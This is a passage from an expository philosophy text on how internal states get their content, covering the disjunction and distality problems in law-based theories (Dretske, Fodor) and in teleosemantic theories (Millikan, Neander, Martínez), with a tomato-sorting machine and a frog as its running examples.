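Armstrong rejected disjunctive properties altogether, and Meinertsen (2020) defends several of his arguments in *Against Disjunctive Properties*. Suppose one object has charge C but lacks mass M, and another has mass M but lacks charge C. Each has C or M, but that doesn't give them anything in common. Having C-or-M also seems to add nothing to an object's causal powers, since the charged object repels like charges because it has C.

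Louise Antony argued in 2003 that some disjunctions correspond to a real similarity. "Cow or bull", for example, applies to domestic cattle. English speakers may need a disjunction where another language has a single word, but the animals share the same thing either way. Meinertsen replies that cows and bulls are not a counterexample to Armstrong's argument, which was about properties that are distinct in the way charge and mass are. Being a cow and being a bull both include being a domestic bovine. This dispute hardly matters for a theory of content, because Antony and Meinertsen agree that cattle have something in common and disagree about whether to call it a disjunctive property.

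Lenny Clapp defended disjunctive properties in 2001 by appealing to shared causal powers. He argued, roughly, that the powers of a multiply realised property are a subset of the powers of each realiser. So if the neural states of humans and reptiles share the power to make the animal withdraw from injury, there can be a real property of being in pain. The idea needs some restriction on which shared powers count, however, since tomatoes and voltage spikes share the power to turn R on. Rosenberg reports a further argument by Lawrence Shapiro that if the physical states share a distinct causal feature that makes each of them realise the function, the functional state is reducible to physics. Shared causal powers that support the reality of a property may therefore also weaken the reason for calling it disjunctive.

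Boyd's property clusters suggest another way for a varied kind to be unified, since its members need not share any one feature. Molina Marchese (2024) explores whether disjunctive properties can count as natural kinds for this reason. If they can, a theory of content could allow a state to represent a varied kind, provided that some mechanism keeps the kind's properties clustered together.

Red is what philosophers call a determinable, and scarlet and crimson are two of its determinates, or more specific ways of being red. Scarlet is not red plus some further feature, whereas a tomato is a fruit with further features. Meinertsen mentions, but rejects, views on which being red is just being carmine, or scarlet, or crimson, and so on through the shades. Even if those views are correct, red is not an arbitrary disjunction. Its shades are ordered by similarity, so if we know how a camera responds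 to scarlet and crimson, we can infer a good deal about how it responds to a shade between them. We could infer much less about the colours between scarlet and navy blue from its responses to those two. A theory of content that excluded every property with a disjunctive definition would risk excluding red, and with it much of what animals perceive.

### Proportional causes

Perhaps we can avoid ranking properties by asking which property best explains an effect. In "Mental Causation" (1992), Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning specific enough to bring the effect about but no more specific than necessary. Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things, pecks at a scarlet triangle. The proportional cause is that the triangle was red. "It was scarlet" is too specific, because Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, and "it was coloured"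 is too general, because she would not have pecked at a blue one. The principle seems to explain why a state that responds to all shades of red represents red rather than scarlet.

In a variation by Alan Penczek, which Meinertsen discusses, the trainers have taught Sophie to peck at red things and also at triangular things. Sophie pecks at a red triangle, but would still have pecked if the object had been only red or only triangular. Sophie would not have pecked if it had been neither, so Penczek concludes that being red-or-triangular was causally effective.

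Meinertsen replies that the disjunction belongs to our explanation of the pecking, not to the causal relation itself. Such caution has independent support. Sartorio (2006), in *Disjunctive Causes*, describes an initial presumption against disjunctive causes, partly because events have locations and it is unclear where a disjunctive event would be. But the reply does not help theories of content that are explicitly about explanation, such as Nicholas Shea's, which still need a reason why the best explanation should not mention a disjunction.

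Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected in 2012 that proportionality favours disjunctive causes in general. Suppose a tomato turned on R in the sorter this morning. By the reasoning we applied to scarlet, "there was a tomato" is too specific, since a voltage spike would also have turned R on. "There was a tomato or a voltage spike" fits the effect better, yet it is a worse explanation, because there was no spike this morning and the engineers have no reason to check the cable. Yablo can reply that being a tomato is not a way of being a tomato-or-spike in the sense that being scarlet is a way of being red. That seems right, but it relies on the distinction between determinables and arbitrary disjunctions that we hoped proportionality would provide.

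Laura Franklin-Hall raised a related problem in 2016 for interventionist accounts of explanation, which are mainly due to James Woodward. On these accounts, X causes Y if some intervention that changed X would thereby change Y, and a better explanation tells us more about how Y would change. X and Y are variables, each of which is a set of alternatives. We could describe the sorter, in good light, with any of these:

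- Tomato, or no tomato. This predicts R correctly except when there is a voltage spike.
- Tomato or voltage spike, or neither. This predicts R correctly every time.
- Tomato, or lemon. This predicts R correctly in the cases it covers, but it leaves out green peppers, spikes and everything else.

If we judge the variables only by how reliably R depends on them, tomato-or-lemon does as well as any. Requiring a variable to cover every possible case would exclude tomato-or-lemon, but then the variable with the spike in it would rank best. Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need a restriction on variables before they compare explanations, and that their account does not itself supply one. Natural properties are an obvious candidate for the restriction. But a theory of content that uses them this way cannot also claim that naturalness follows from causal explanation.

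### A test for arbitrary disjunctions

The jade and money cases suggest a test that doesn't depend on wording. To test a disjunction F-or-G, we consider an effect that F's have, other than the one that led us to combine F with G, and check whether whatever explains that effect in F's is also present in G's. The disjunction is arbitrary if this holds for none of the effects we care about, and not arbitrary if it holds for many of them. If we didn't exclude the original effect, "tomato or voltage spike" would pass merely because both turn R on.

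| Disjunction | A further effect or feature of the first disjunct | Is its explanation present in the second? |
|---|---|---|
| African or non-African emerald | It scratches glass | Yes, the same crystal structure |
| Scarlet or crimson thing | It looks dark through a green filter | Yes, both reflect little green light |
| Silver coin or banknote | Shopkeepers accept it | Yes, they expect others to accept it |
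| Jadeite or nephrite | It has a refractive index of about 1.66 | No, nephrite has a different chemical structure |
| Tomato or red ball in poor light | It looks red and round to a second camera | Yes, both have that colour and shape |
| Tomato or red ball in poor light | It makes good soup | No |
| Tomato or voltage spike | It appears in a second camera's picture | No |

The test does not solve Goodman's riddle, because someone who starts from tomons could offer explanations in terms of tomons. To reject those explanations, we need Lewis's assumption that some basic vocabularies are better than others. The test also requires knowledge of mechanisms. People who applied it to jade before chemists had analysed the material would have got the wrong answer, and researchers who study a brain or a large neural network may be in the same position.

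Even with complete knowledge, the answer depends on which effects we choose, as the two rows about the red ball show. Tomatoes and badly lit red balls belong together if we care about what the camera and the network do, and R may then represent both without representing anything arbitrary. But if we care about what happens in the cans, we have to keep the tomatoes and the balls apart.

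## Theories that fix content by laws

The most direct law-based theory of content holds that an internal state represents whatever property lawfully produces it. Fred Dretske developed an influential version in a 1981 book, using the view that laws are relations between properties. In 1984, Jerry Fodor gave the best-known formulation of the theory's main difficulty, the disjunction problem, and in 1987 he published a solution.

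### Information as lawful dependence

The reading on a fuel gauge carries information about the tank because it depends on how much fuel there is. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines this relation in terms of probability. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F if

P(*s* is F | *r* and *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is F | *k*) < 1.

Here *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the situation, so the second condition means that the signal has to add something.

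These probabilities have to come from laws. A neural state can carry the information that an object is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic, even if every nearby sphere happens to be plastic. Dretske's account therefore excludes both "from the one farm" and "tomato before 2030 or lemon from 2030" as contents of R.

Dretske required a probability of exactly 1 for a signal to carry information. With a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that something is F and the information that it is G, each at 0.91, but not the information that it is both, since the probability of both might be only 0.83. Information would also be lost in copying, because a chain of links that are each 91% reliable would soon fall below the threshold. And if all you know about a ball is that it came from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that it is red, even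 though the probability is 0.94.

A signal usually carries many pieces of information at once. For example, a signal that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, and that it is a circle or a square. In the book chapter *Covariance III*, Robert Cummins explains that Dretske selected a single content by choosing the piece of information that contains the others and that no other piece contains. This rules out disjunctions that a signal carries only because it carries one of the disjuncts. If R came on only for tomatoes, it would carry the information "tomato or submarine", but only because it carried the information "tomato".

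The step doesn't help when the second disjunct is a real cause. Suppose, using invented figures, that when R is on, the cause is a tomato in 90% of cases, a red ball in poor light in 8%, and something like a voltage spike in the other 2%. Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1, so R does not carry the information that there is a tomato. The probability of "tomato or red ball in poor light" is still only 0.98. Only a disjunction that covers every cause of R has a probability of 1, and R can never be wrong about that disjunction. Dretske tried to allow for error by tying content to what a state indicates during a learning period, when conditions are good enough for the state to be perfectly reliable.

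### The disjunction problem

The difficulty remains if we drop the demand for certainty and use the simple formula, on which a state represents P if it is a law that P's cause the state. Consider a mental state H that means *horse*. Its owner sees a cow on a dark night and takes it for a horse. We would like to call this an error, but the formula leads somewhere else:

1. It is a law that horses cause H.
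2. It is also a law that cows on dark nights cause H, because in the dark they look like horses.
3. According to the formula, H represents whatever lawfully causes it.
4. So H represents horses or cows on dark nights.
5. The animal is a cow on a dark night, so H is correct.

We can repeat these steps for any error, and also for causes that involve no error. Boghossian points out that thinking about platypuses may lead someone to think about cows. That is an ordinary train of thought, but on the simple formula the second thought would mean *cow or platypus-thought*.

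Cummins rejects the reply that cows are not a reliable cause of H. He argues in the preceding chapter, *Covariance II*, that any cause becomes reliable if we describe the circumstances in enough detail, and that some mistakes are systematic anyway, as when someone takes every shrew for a mouse.

A naturalness requirement solves part of the problem by excluding "tomato or voltage spike" as an arbitrary disjunction. But two laws remain, one about tomatoes and one about spikes, and each property is natural enough on its own. The formula now gives R two separate contents instead of one disjunctive content. We still need a reason to say that tomatoes determine R's content and spikes do not.

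"Tomato or red ball in poor light" is harder to exclude, since the two look alike on camera. Even if we excluded it, we could replace it with a property whose definition contains no "or". Roche and Sober make this point in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs* with a frog that snaps at flies and sometimes at small pellets. We can ask why the frog's state means "fly" and not "fly or pellet", but also why it doesn't mean "dark object", which would make the state correct for pellets too. The general problem, as they present it, is why a state has the content X and not something logically weaker, such as X-or-Y, or logically stronger, such as X-and-Z.

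For R, the property of looking like a tomato to this camera corresponds to "dark object". Every ball that turns R on has that property, and it is natural enough for optics. Excluding arbitrary disjunctions therefore does not solve the disjunction problem.

### Choosing a content by probability

We might hope to pick out R's content from the statistics. Two more figures allow us to compare the candidates. Suppose that R comes on for 95% of tomatoes and for 40% of red balls in poor light. R is on with a tomato present 45% of the time (0.5 × 0.90), so tomatoes must be present 0.45 ÷ 0.95, or about 47%, of the time. By the same reasoning, red balls in poor light are present 0.04 ÷ 0.40, or 10%, of the time. For the disjunction we then get

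P(R | tomato or ball in poor light) = (0.45 + 0.04) ÷ (0.474 + 0.10) ≈ 0.85.

The table adds two candidates. The first is a well-lit tomato. We assume that 80% of tomatoes are well lit and that R comes on for 98% of those. The second is an event inside the machine, a tomato-like image on the camera's sensor. We assume that R comes on 99% of the time when there is such an image and 1% of the time when there isn't, regardless of what is on the belt.

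| Condition | P(condition) | P(condition given R) | P(R given condition) | Rise in the condition's probability, given R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Red ball in poor light | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Tomato or red ball in poor light | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| Well-lit tomato | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| Tomato-like image on the sensor | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

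Suppose first that R represents the condition that is most probable when R is on. The disjunction is then a better candidate than "tomato", because its probability is 0.98 rather than 0.90. Adding a disjunct never lowers the probability, and raises it whenever the new disjunct covers a further case. So this rule favours ever wider disjunctions, up to "anything at all", which has a probability of 1.

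If R instead represents the condition that makes R most probable, "tomato" beats the disjunction by 0.95 to 0.85, because R doesn't occur for most of the balls. But "well-lit tomato" scores higher still, at 0.98. The rate at which R occurs for all tomatoes is an average of its rates for well-lit and badly lit ones, so unless those two rates are equal, one is higher than the average. The same is true of well-lit tomatoes with and without their stalks, and so on, so the rule favours ever narrower conditions.

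The measure in the last column does better. It subtracts the condition's probability in general from its probability when R is on. "Tomato" scores higher than both the wider disjunction and the narrower condition, and only the image on the sensor scores higher than "tomato". But if the highest score determined content, R would represent an event inside the machine rather than anything on the belt. A theory has to explain why a state can represent a distant cause rather than a nearer one in the same causal chain, which philosophers call the distality problem.

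Roche and Sober prove in *Disjunction and Distality* that the problem extends beyond this example's numbers. In the sorter, what is on the belt affects R only through the image. Tomatoes produce a tomato-like image about 96% of the time, so R's rate for tomatoes is a weighted average of its 99% rate with the image and its 1% rate without it, which must be below 99%. The same holds for any cause that works through an intermediate step but doesn't always produce it. Roche and Sober also prove that the nearer cause does better on the measure in the last column.

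Roche and Sober tested eight simple theories that use only probabilities to choose among a state's causes, along with 240 combinations of them. Some of these theories solve the disjunction problem and others solve the distality problem, but none solves both. The test was lenient, since a theory passed if it gave the right answer on at least one assignment of probabilities. They also found one further formula, which uses the squares of the probabilities, that passes both tests, but it fails a slightly harder version of the disjunction problem in which each disjunct makes the state more likely. Roche and Sober do not conclude that purely probabilistic theories are hopeless, and compare them to a research programme in biology that has not yet solved all its problems.

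Sober, Lawrence Shapiro and Roche defend such theories against a different charge, that they cannot allow for misrepresentation, in a 2018 conference abstract, *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*. They observe that misrepresentation is obviously possible if a belief's content is whatever the belief is positively correlated with. R, for example, raises the probability of a tomato from 0.47 to 0.90 and can still be on when there is no tomato. But R also raises the probability of the disjunction, from 0.57 to 0.98. A theory can therefore allow for error without determining which of R's responses are errors.

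Combining probability with naturalness gives better results. Robert Rupert proposed in 1999 that a simple mental term for a natural kind refers to the kind whose members cause it most efficiently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a creature in which a mental term occurs in four of six encounters with one kind, all three with a second and one of four with a third. The term refers to the second kind, although the first has caused it more often. Rupert's theory rules out the disjunction, the well-lit tomato and probably the image on the sensor as contents of R, because they are not natural kinds.

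That leaves "tomato", but the theory can still assign content that is too narrow. If R comes on for 97% of plum tomatoes and 94% of other tomatoes, and plum tomatoes count as a kind, then R represents only plum tomatoes. The theory also covers only natural kinds, so it does not apply to states that represent colours or shapes.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution ranks the laws instead of counting cases. Cows on dark nights cause H only because horses do. If horses stopped causing H, such cows would stop too. But someone who learned to tell cows from horses in the dark would still respond to horses. So the cow law depends on the horse law, and the horse law does not depend on the cow law. For R to represent tomatoes, it is enough that three conditions hold:

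1. It is a law that tomatoes cause R.
2. If anything else causes R, the law by which it does so depends on the tomato law, and the tomato law does not depend on that law.
3. This dependence exists now, and is not just a fact about how R came to respond as it does.

The law that tomatoes or badly lit balls cause R also depends on the tomato law, so the disjunction is not R's content. The third condition excludes cases like that of Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food made it salivate first, but salivation does not represent food.

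Boghossian explains "depends" here in terms of possible worlds, a formulation Fodor sometimes adopted despite misgivings. There must be a possible world in which tomatoes and nothing else cause R, and it must be closer to the actual world than any in which other things cause R and tomatoes don't. Closeness matters because there are surely remote possible worlds in which R responds only to lemons. Boghossian argues that the theory needs a world in which tomatoes are the only cause, because otherwise we could not distinguish dependence on tomatoes from dependence on some complicated disjunction. This is awkward for Fodor, who had criticised other theories for assuming circumstances in which only the represented thing causes the state.

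Cummins questions whether the dependence is asymmetric. In the sorter, tomatoes and badly lit balls both turn R on by producing a tomato-like image, and we can interrupt this process at different points.

| Change | Do tomatoes still turn R on? | Do red balls in poor light still turn R on? |
|---|---|---|
| The network stops responding to tomato-like images | No | No |
| Growers switch to a variety that isn't red or round | No | Yes |
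| A better camera shows surface texture in poor light | Yes | No |

Fodor needs it to be the case that if tomatoes didn't cause R, badly lit balls wouldn't either, which holds under the first change but not the second. He also needs it to be the case that tomatoes could still cause R if the balls didn't. This requires the third change, since the first would stop both from causing R. Cummins objects that we get the asymmetry only by imagining a different sort of change for each claim. He admits that he can't refute someone who builds this into the definition, but he doubts that such a definition would explain why a state has the content it has.

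The possible-worlds formulation avoids this inconsistency because it compares the third change directly with the second. But the result may then depend on facts that seem irrelevant to what R represents. If the growers are about to switch varieties and the cannery can't afford a better camera, the world in which only the balls turn R on may be the closer one, and R would then fail to represent tomatoes.

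Some causes of R don't depend on the tomato law. Voltage spikes, for example, would turn R on even if tomatoes never did. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised this objection in 1994 about electrodes, which can presumably set off almost any brain state. If there are such causes, the second condition fails and the theory assigns R no content. A naturalness requirement can't help here, because being a voltage spike is a natural, non-disjunctive property.

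Indistinguishable kinds cause the opposite problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows with jadeite and nephrite. For someone who can't tell the two minerals apart, neither can stop causing the state unless the other does too. The laws linking them to the state depend on each other, so the state represents neither mineral. It doesn't represent jade either, because the law linking jade to the state would fail along with the other two.

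The distality problem also arises here. If tomato-like images stopped causing R, tomatoes would stop causing it too. But if tomatoes came to look different, the images they produce now would still cause R. The tomato law therefore seems to depend on a law about images, so R should represent the image rather than the tomato.

Fodor's reply concerns human thinkers. Depending on what else they believe, people can recognise a cow from almost any glimpse, sound or smell. If their mental symbol for cows meant something sensory instead, it would have to mean an open-ended disjunction of stimuli, and Fodor holds that a simple mental symbol cannot have such a disjunction as its content. In effect, he adds a naturalness requirement to asymmetric dependence.

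This reply works better for people than for the sorter. The glimpses, sounds and smells belong together because they all come from cows, whereas the images that turn R on resemble one another. Even for people, the reply solves only half of the problem. The encyclopedia points out that a particular look or sound would still cause the state even if cows no longer produced it. The laws about looks and sounds therefore do not depend on the cow law, so "cow" still fails to meet the second condition.

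A last objection is that the theory presupposes what it should explain. It says that foxes cause a person's "dog" state only because dogs do, and the natural explanation, that people mistake foxes for dogs, already assumes that the state means *dog*. Fodor answered a similar charge by saying that a theory of content only has to specify the connection between state and world without using words like "means", whatever mechanism produces the connection. Cummins compares this to defining caloric, the fluid that people once took heat to be, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove. The definition is not circular, but it does not tell us what caloric is. The comparison seems fair if we want to know why one causal connection depends on the other, but it is less damaging if we only want to know which content a state has and can establish the dependence without first knowing that content.

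### Properties that no law mentions

People also represent properties that don't seem to figure in any law. Fodor calls these properties nonnomic, and his example is being a crumpled shirt. Laws apply to such a shirt because of its weight or the chemistry of its fibres, but not because it is a crumpled shirt. The same goes for being a left shoe, or being a certain distance from the Eiffel Tower.

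In a 1986 paper, Fodor proposed that the mark of having mental representations is the ability to respond to nonnomic properties, which are properties that do not figure in laws. Silvers (1989), in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*, explains that the proposal responds to a worry that, without some principled limit, we might have no reason to deny representations even to paper clips. Single-celled paramecia, for example, swim away from bright light. Since the intensity of light figures in laws, a law can connect the light directly to the swimming, so we don't need to mention representations.

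Fred irons a shirt because it is crumpled, even though no law connects crumpled shirts to ironing. Fodor's explanation is that the shirt's physical properties lawfully cause sensory states in Fred, from which he infers that it is a crumpled shirt. Given his other attitudes, representing it as a crumpled shirt then lawfully leads him to iron it. This law is about the representation, so no law about crumpled shirts is necessary.

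Campbell (1990), in *Semantic properties and the computational model of mind*, replies that if this account is right, the physical properties of the shirt are enough to explain each case of ironing. We then need some way to tell when a creature is responding to a nonnomic property and not just to the physical properties that go with it. Otherwise, someone could claim that paramecia respond to the sun as such and mistake lamps for it.

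Fodor admitted that he had no strict criterion, but he suggested three signs that a creature is responding to the nonnomic property:

- The creature says that it saw a crumpled shirt.
- Its behaviour matches the presence of crumpled shirts better than it matches any one set of physical properties.
- Other creatures in the same circumstances behave differently, perhaps because they know different things.

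These signs separate people from paramecia, but Campbell asks how we could know they are good signs. On Fodor's account, the only difference between responding to a crumpled shirt as such and responding to its physical properties is that the first involves a representation. So we would have to know which creatures have representations before we could use the proposal to find out.

Campbell also raises the disjunction problem again. Suppose Fred calls for help whenever he sees an accident, but film stunts always fool him. His calls then match "accident or film stunt" better than they match "accident". We need a principled reason to ignore the better match, and Fodor's three signs do not provide one.

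Silvers likewise judges Fodor's arguments inconclusive because of counterexamples. Although the proposal fails as a test for representations, the observation behind it still holds. People do think about crumpled shirts, and a theory that requires a law for every represented property has to allow for this.

### Simple and complex states

One way to allow for it is to relax what counts as a law. Campbell notes that if someone built a machine that reliably detected crumpled shirts, a lawlike relation would hold between crumpled shirts and the machine's output, so the property would be nomic after all. People recognise crumpled shirts most of the time, which suggests at least a statistical law. But on this view almost anything that people can learn to recognise is nomic. On Fodor's later theory, each basic concept gets its content separately, from a lawful connection with a property. Jacob (2020),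 in *Coping with informational atomism*, similarly argues that this theory leads to a "bloated or unwieldy" category of nomic properties.

The relaxed requirement still excludes "from the one farm" and "tomato before 2030 or lemon from 2030", but it can't distinguish among the properties that do cause R, such as being a tomato, a badly lit ball or a tomato-like image. A stricter requirement, limited to the laws of established sciences, would exclude more of these candidates, but it would also exclude the property of being a shirt.

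The other way is to apply the requirement only to simple states. A thought about a crumpled shirt may combine a state that represents shirts with a state that represents being crumpled. Laws would then have to fix only the contents of the parts, and the content of the whole would follow from the parts and how they combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same strategy for unicorns, which cannot cause anything because they do not exist. A thought about a unicorn could combine representations of a horse, a horn and the relation between them.

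Theories that use this strategy have to allow for thoughts about arbitrary disjunctions, because people have them. Anyone who has followed the example of the tomatoes and the later lemons has represented the kind of property that the naturalness requirement excludes. They did this by combining ideas of tomatoes, lemons and a date with the word "or". That word needs a separate explanation, because it does not stand for anything that could cause a mental state. According to the encyclopedia, logical terms may instead get their meanings from their relations to other terms.

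So the naturalness and nomic requirements are plausible only for states that do not get their content from representational parts. Sentences give us some idea of the parts of a person's thoughts, but to find the parts of R we would have to look inside the network. Suppose the engineers found that R occurs only when two other states do, one that also comes on for red peppers and one that also comes on for lemons and green apples. R might then represent "red and round" by combining *red* with *round*, even if the combination appeared in no law.

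## Theories that fix content by function

Law-based theories fix the content of an internal state by what activates it, but most states are activated by too many things. Teleosemantic theories appeal instead to what the state is for. A heart that has stopped beating still has the function of pumping blood, so a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. If internal states have functions too, they can fail in a similar way, and a theory of content can classify their activation by some causes as a mistake.

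Most teleosemantic theories explain an item's function by its history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) prefers an account on which an item's function is, roughly, whatever earlier items of the same type did that caused natural selection to favour them. Hearts make a thumping noise, but this isn't one of their functions because the noise didn't help our ancestors survive. Learning can also give a state its function, but the standard example is an inborn reflex.

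### What the frog's signal represents

A frog shoots out its tongue at small dark things that move past it. These are usually flies, but the frog will also snap at a pellet on a fine wire. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, simplifies the biology to an array of cells that respond to the image on the frog's retina, each of which sends the tongue to a different place. The firing of a cell is the frog's signal, and philosophers disagree about whether it represents a small dark moving thing, a fly, or food at the place where the cell sends the tongue.

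Ruth Millikan treats a representation as a message between two systems that evolved to cooperate, a producer that makes it and a consumer that acts on it. In the frog, the producer is the visual system and the consumer is the machinery that moves the tongue. To find the content, we look at past cases in which the consumer's response helped frogs survive, and ask what had to be true for the response to work in the usual way. The tongue can feed the frog only if there is food where it lands, so the signal represents frog food, whatever its appearance or species.

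But besides food, a frog's successful snap requires oxygen and gravity, which Millikan's defenders can set aside because they are present whether or not the signal occurs. It also requires that the fly carry no disease and that no hungry crow be nearby. Karen Neander objected in 1995 that Millikan's theory includes all such conditions in the signal's content. In her example, a male hoverfly chases a female, and the chase leads to descendants only if the female is fertile and lives long enough to lay eggs. Millikan answered that the producer must be sensitive to signs of whatever the signal represents, and that a male hoverfly's eyes pick up no signs of fertility.

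Martínez shows that this answer fails on an ordinary probabilistic notion of information. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10% of the things that fly past a male are females, and that his detector fires for 90% of females, fertile or not, and for 5% of everything else. It then fires for 13.5% of all the things that fly past but for 90% of fertile females, so its firing makes a fertile female more probable, even though the male cannot tell fertile females from infertile ones.

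David Papineau also starts from how a representation is used. In his original theory of beliefs and desires, a desire represents the result that selection or learning favoured it for producing. A belief represents the condition under which actions based on it will satisfy the desires it works with. In 2016 he extended the approach to simpler animals and limited the relevant function to what the consumer does on its own. The frog's tongue system catches flying insects, so the signal represents a flying insect. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, doubts that this limit keeps the content from becoming too specific. The frog has no other system for ensuring that the insects are not poisonous, so we could equally say that the tongue system's function is to catch non-poisonous ones.

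Neander's own theory starts from the system that produces a state. If selection favoured a sensory system because a certain kind of thing caused it to go into a certain state, the state represents that kind of thing. A frog's visual system is sensitive to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value or to whether something is a true fly. Selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no ancestor had, so the frog's signal represents something small, dark and moving. Light on the retina also causes the signal, but Neander excludes it because responding to the light was a means of responding to the thing that reflected it.

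On this theory, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no error. Errors are still possible, since a frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. Neander argues that contents of this kind suit research on how frogs and toads pick out their prey. Shea replies that we can ask how an animal detects what it represents only if what it represents may differ from the features it responds to. If a toad's signal represents nothing but small dark moving things, its content does little to explain why the toad does badly in a place full of small dark things that are not flies.

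Paul Pietroski's thought experiment about creatures called kimu supports Neander. A mutation makes the kimu respond to red, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise. Selection favours this response because the climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. On Millikan's theory, their internal state therefore represents a snorf-free direction, even though a living kimu may never have met a snorf and would run towards a red flag surrounded by snorf. Shea accepts this result, and suggests that it seems wrong partly because we imagine the kimu having conscious experiences of red. The dispute is then about whether a state's content should explain what triggers the behaviour or why it succeeds.

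### Selection for a property

All these theories rely on facts about what selection favoured. Fodor objected in 1990 that selection cannot distinguish between properties that always occur together. Suppose that flies were the only small dark moving things where frogs evolved. Snapping at flies and snapping at small dark moving things would then have produced the same meals and the same offspring. The objection also applies to "fly or pellet". If ancestral frogs never met a pellet, every fly-or-pellet they ate was a fly. We could then describe the reflex as evolved for catching flies or for catching flies-or-pellets, and whether a frog today makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet would depend on which description we chose.

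Shea answers that selection is a causal process, and that we cannot replace one property with another in a causal explanation just because the same things have both. Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* things from selection *for* a property. Suppose a sieve in the cannery lets only small tomatoes through, in a year when all the small tomatoes are yellow. The sieve selects yellow tomatoes, but it selects *for* smallness, because a large yellow tomato would not get through. Similarly, frogs survived because what they swallowed was nutritious, not because it was a fly-or-pellet, since a frog that swallowed a pellet would have gone hungry.

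This is a good answer to "fly or pellet" but a less complete one to "small dark moving thing". Darkness doesn't nourish a frog, but it helps cause the signal that leads to the meal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with a population of antelopes in which selection favoured a new form of haemoglobin. The new form increased their uptake of oxygen, which let them move to higher ground, where they found richer pasture and became healthier. Every step helps explain why the new form spread. In the frog, too, the look of the prey and its food value are both causes, at different stages of the same process. The appeal to causation excludes properties that merely accompany the causes, but it leaves several properties that are causes.

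A history of selection also fails to rule out properties like grue, unless we add something. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, describes a pattern that every past success fits. Before some future time *t*, a frog catches an insect and digests it. After *t*, it catches a pellet, which passes through it harmlessly, and a kindly researcher then gives it some food. If following this pattern counts as doing what its ancestors did, a frog that snaps at a pellet after *t* has represented its surroundings correctly. Bergman answers that the new case must resemble the old ones naturally, and that teleosemanticists may take the distinction between natural and grue-like resemblance for granted, since many other areas of philosophy need it too. That seems reasonable, but it means that a history of selection cannot replace the naturalness requirement, because the history up to *t*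 fits both the natural pattern and the grue-like one.

### Democritus and the peaches

Martínez uses the imaginary creature Democritus, which eats orange round things that are mostly peaches, to work out exactly what selection leaves open. Democritus's mechanism *indicates* a property F if the mechanism is more likely to be on when F is present than it is in general, and this is not a matter of chance. Two matrices describe how it performs as a detector of F. The indication profile gives the probability of each response when F is present and when F is absent:

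| | Mechanism on | Mechanism off |
|---|---|---|
| F present | Probability of a hit | Probability of a miss |
| F absent | Probability of a false alarm | Probability of a correct rejection |

The fitness matrix has the same four cells, but each contains that outcome's average effect on the number of offspring. To get the mechanism's fitness contribution as a detector of F, we multiply the matching cells of the two matrices, weight the top row by P(F) and the bottom row by P(not F), and add the results.

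Suppose that every peach is orange and round, and that 100 typical situations include 16 with a sound peach, two with a rotten peach and two with an orange gourd. Democritus gains 12 units of fitness from each sound peach, and loses 6 from each rotten peach and 5 from each gourd. The other 80 situations contain nothing orange and round, so the mechanism stays off and his fitness does not change. These numbers are invented.

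| | As a detector of orange round things | As a detector of peaches | As a detector of sound peaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the property is present | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Hit rate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average value of a hit | 8.5 | 10 | 12 |
| False-alarm rate | 0 | 0.024 | 0.048 |
| Average value of a false alarm | None occur | −5 | −5.5 |
| Fitness contribution | 1.7 | 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7 | 1.92 − 0.22 = 1.7 |

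The equality does not depend on these numbers. P(F) multiplied by the hit rate is the proportion of situations in which F is present and the mechanism is on, and the same goes for the other three cells. The calculation therefore sorts the situations into four groups, multiplies each group's proportion by its average value, and adds the results. The result is the average value of all the situations, however we sort them. We would get 1.7 even for the property *peach before 2030 or lemon from 2030*, as long as the 100 situations all come before 2030.

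The columns differ in other respects. The mechanism never makes a mistake when counted as a detector of orange round things. It makes some when counted as a detector of sound peaches, but its correct detections are then more useful. Martínez calls the easily detected properties "low" and the directly useful ones "high". Neander's theory favours low properties and Millikan's favours high ones, but both kinds of property are part of the same explanation of why the mechanism spread.

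### Building content from a cluster

Martínez concludes that we shouldn't pick one property from this range at all. The mechanism spread because low and high properties kept occurring together, and because something in the environment kept them together. He therefore builds the content out of the properties and that cause, in three steps:

1. Start with a "seed", a set of detectable and useful properties whose occurring together helped the mechanism to spread, such as being orange and round and being nutritious.
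2. Find the process that kept the properties in the seed together. In this case it is the reproduction of peaches.
3. Add every other property that the same process keeps together with the seed, such as being unpoisoned and having a certain kind of DNA.

The result is a property cluster of the kind Boyd described, and the English word for it is "peach". If we had started with a different seed, such as looking like a peach and being good for digestion, we would have reached the same cluster. The recipe also allows for error. If someone shows Democritus a cardboard orange, the mechanism activates and misrepresents it as a peach.

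More than one process may keep the seed together. If the whole Earth were a single self-regulating system, for example, the process that keeps peaches nutritious would also keep a core of iron and nickel beneath them, and the core would become part of the content. To prevent this, Martínez chooses the process whose cluster lies entirely within the cluster of every rival process. He admits that such a process may not always exist. He also leaves for later work how to separate peach reproduction from the processes it relies on, such as those that maintain fertile soil and oxygen in the air.

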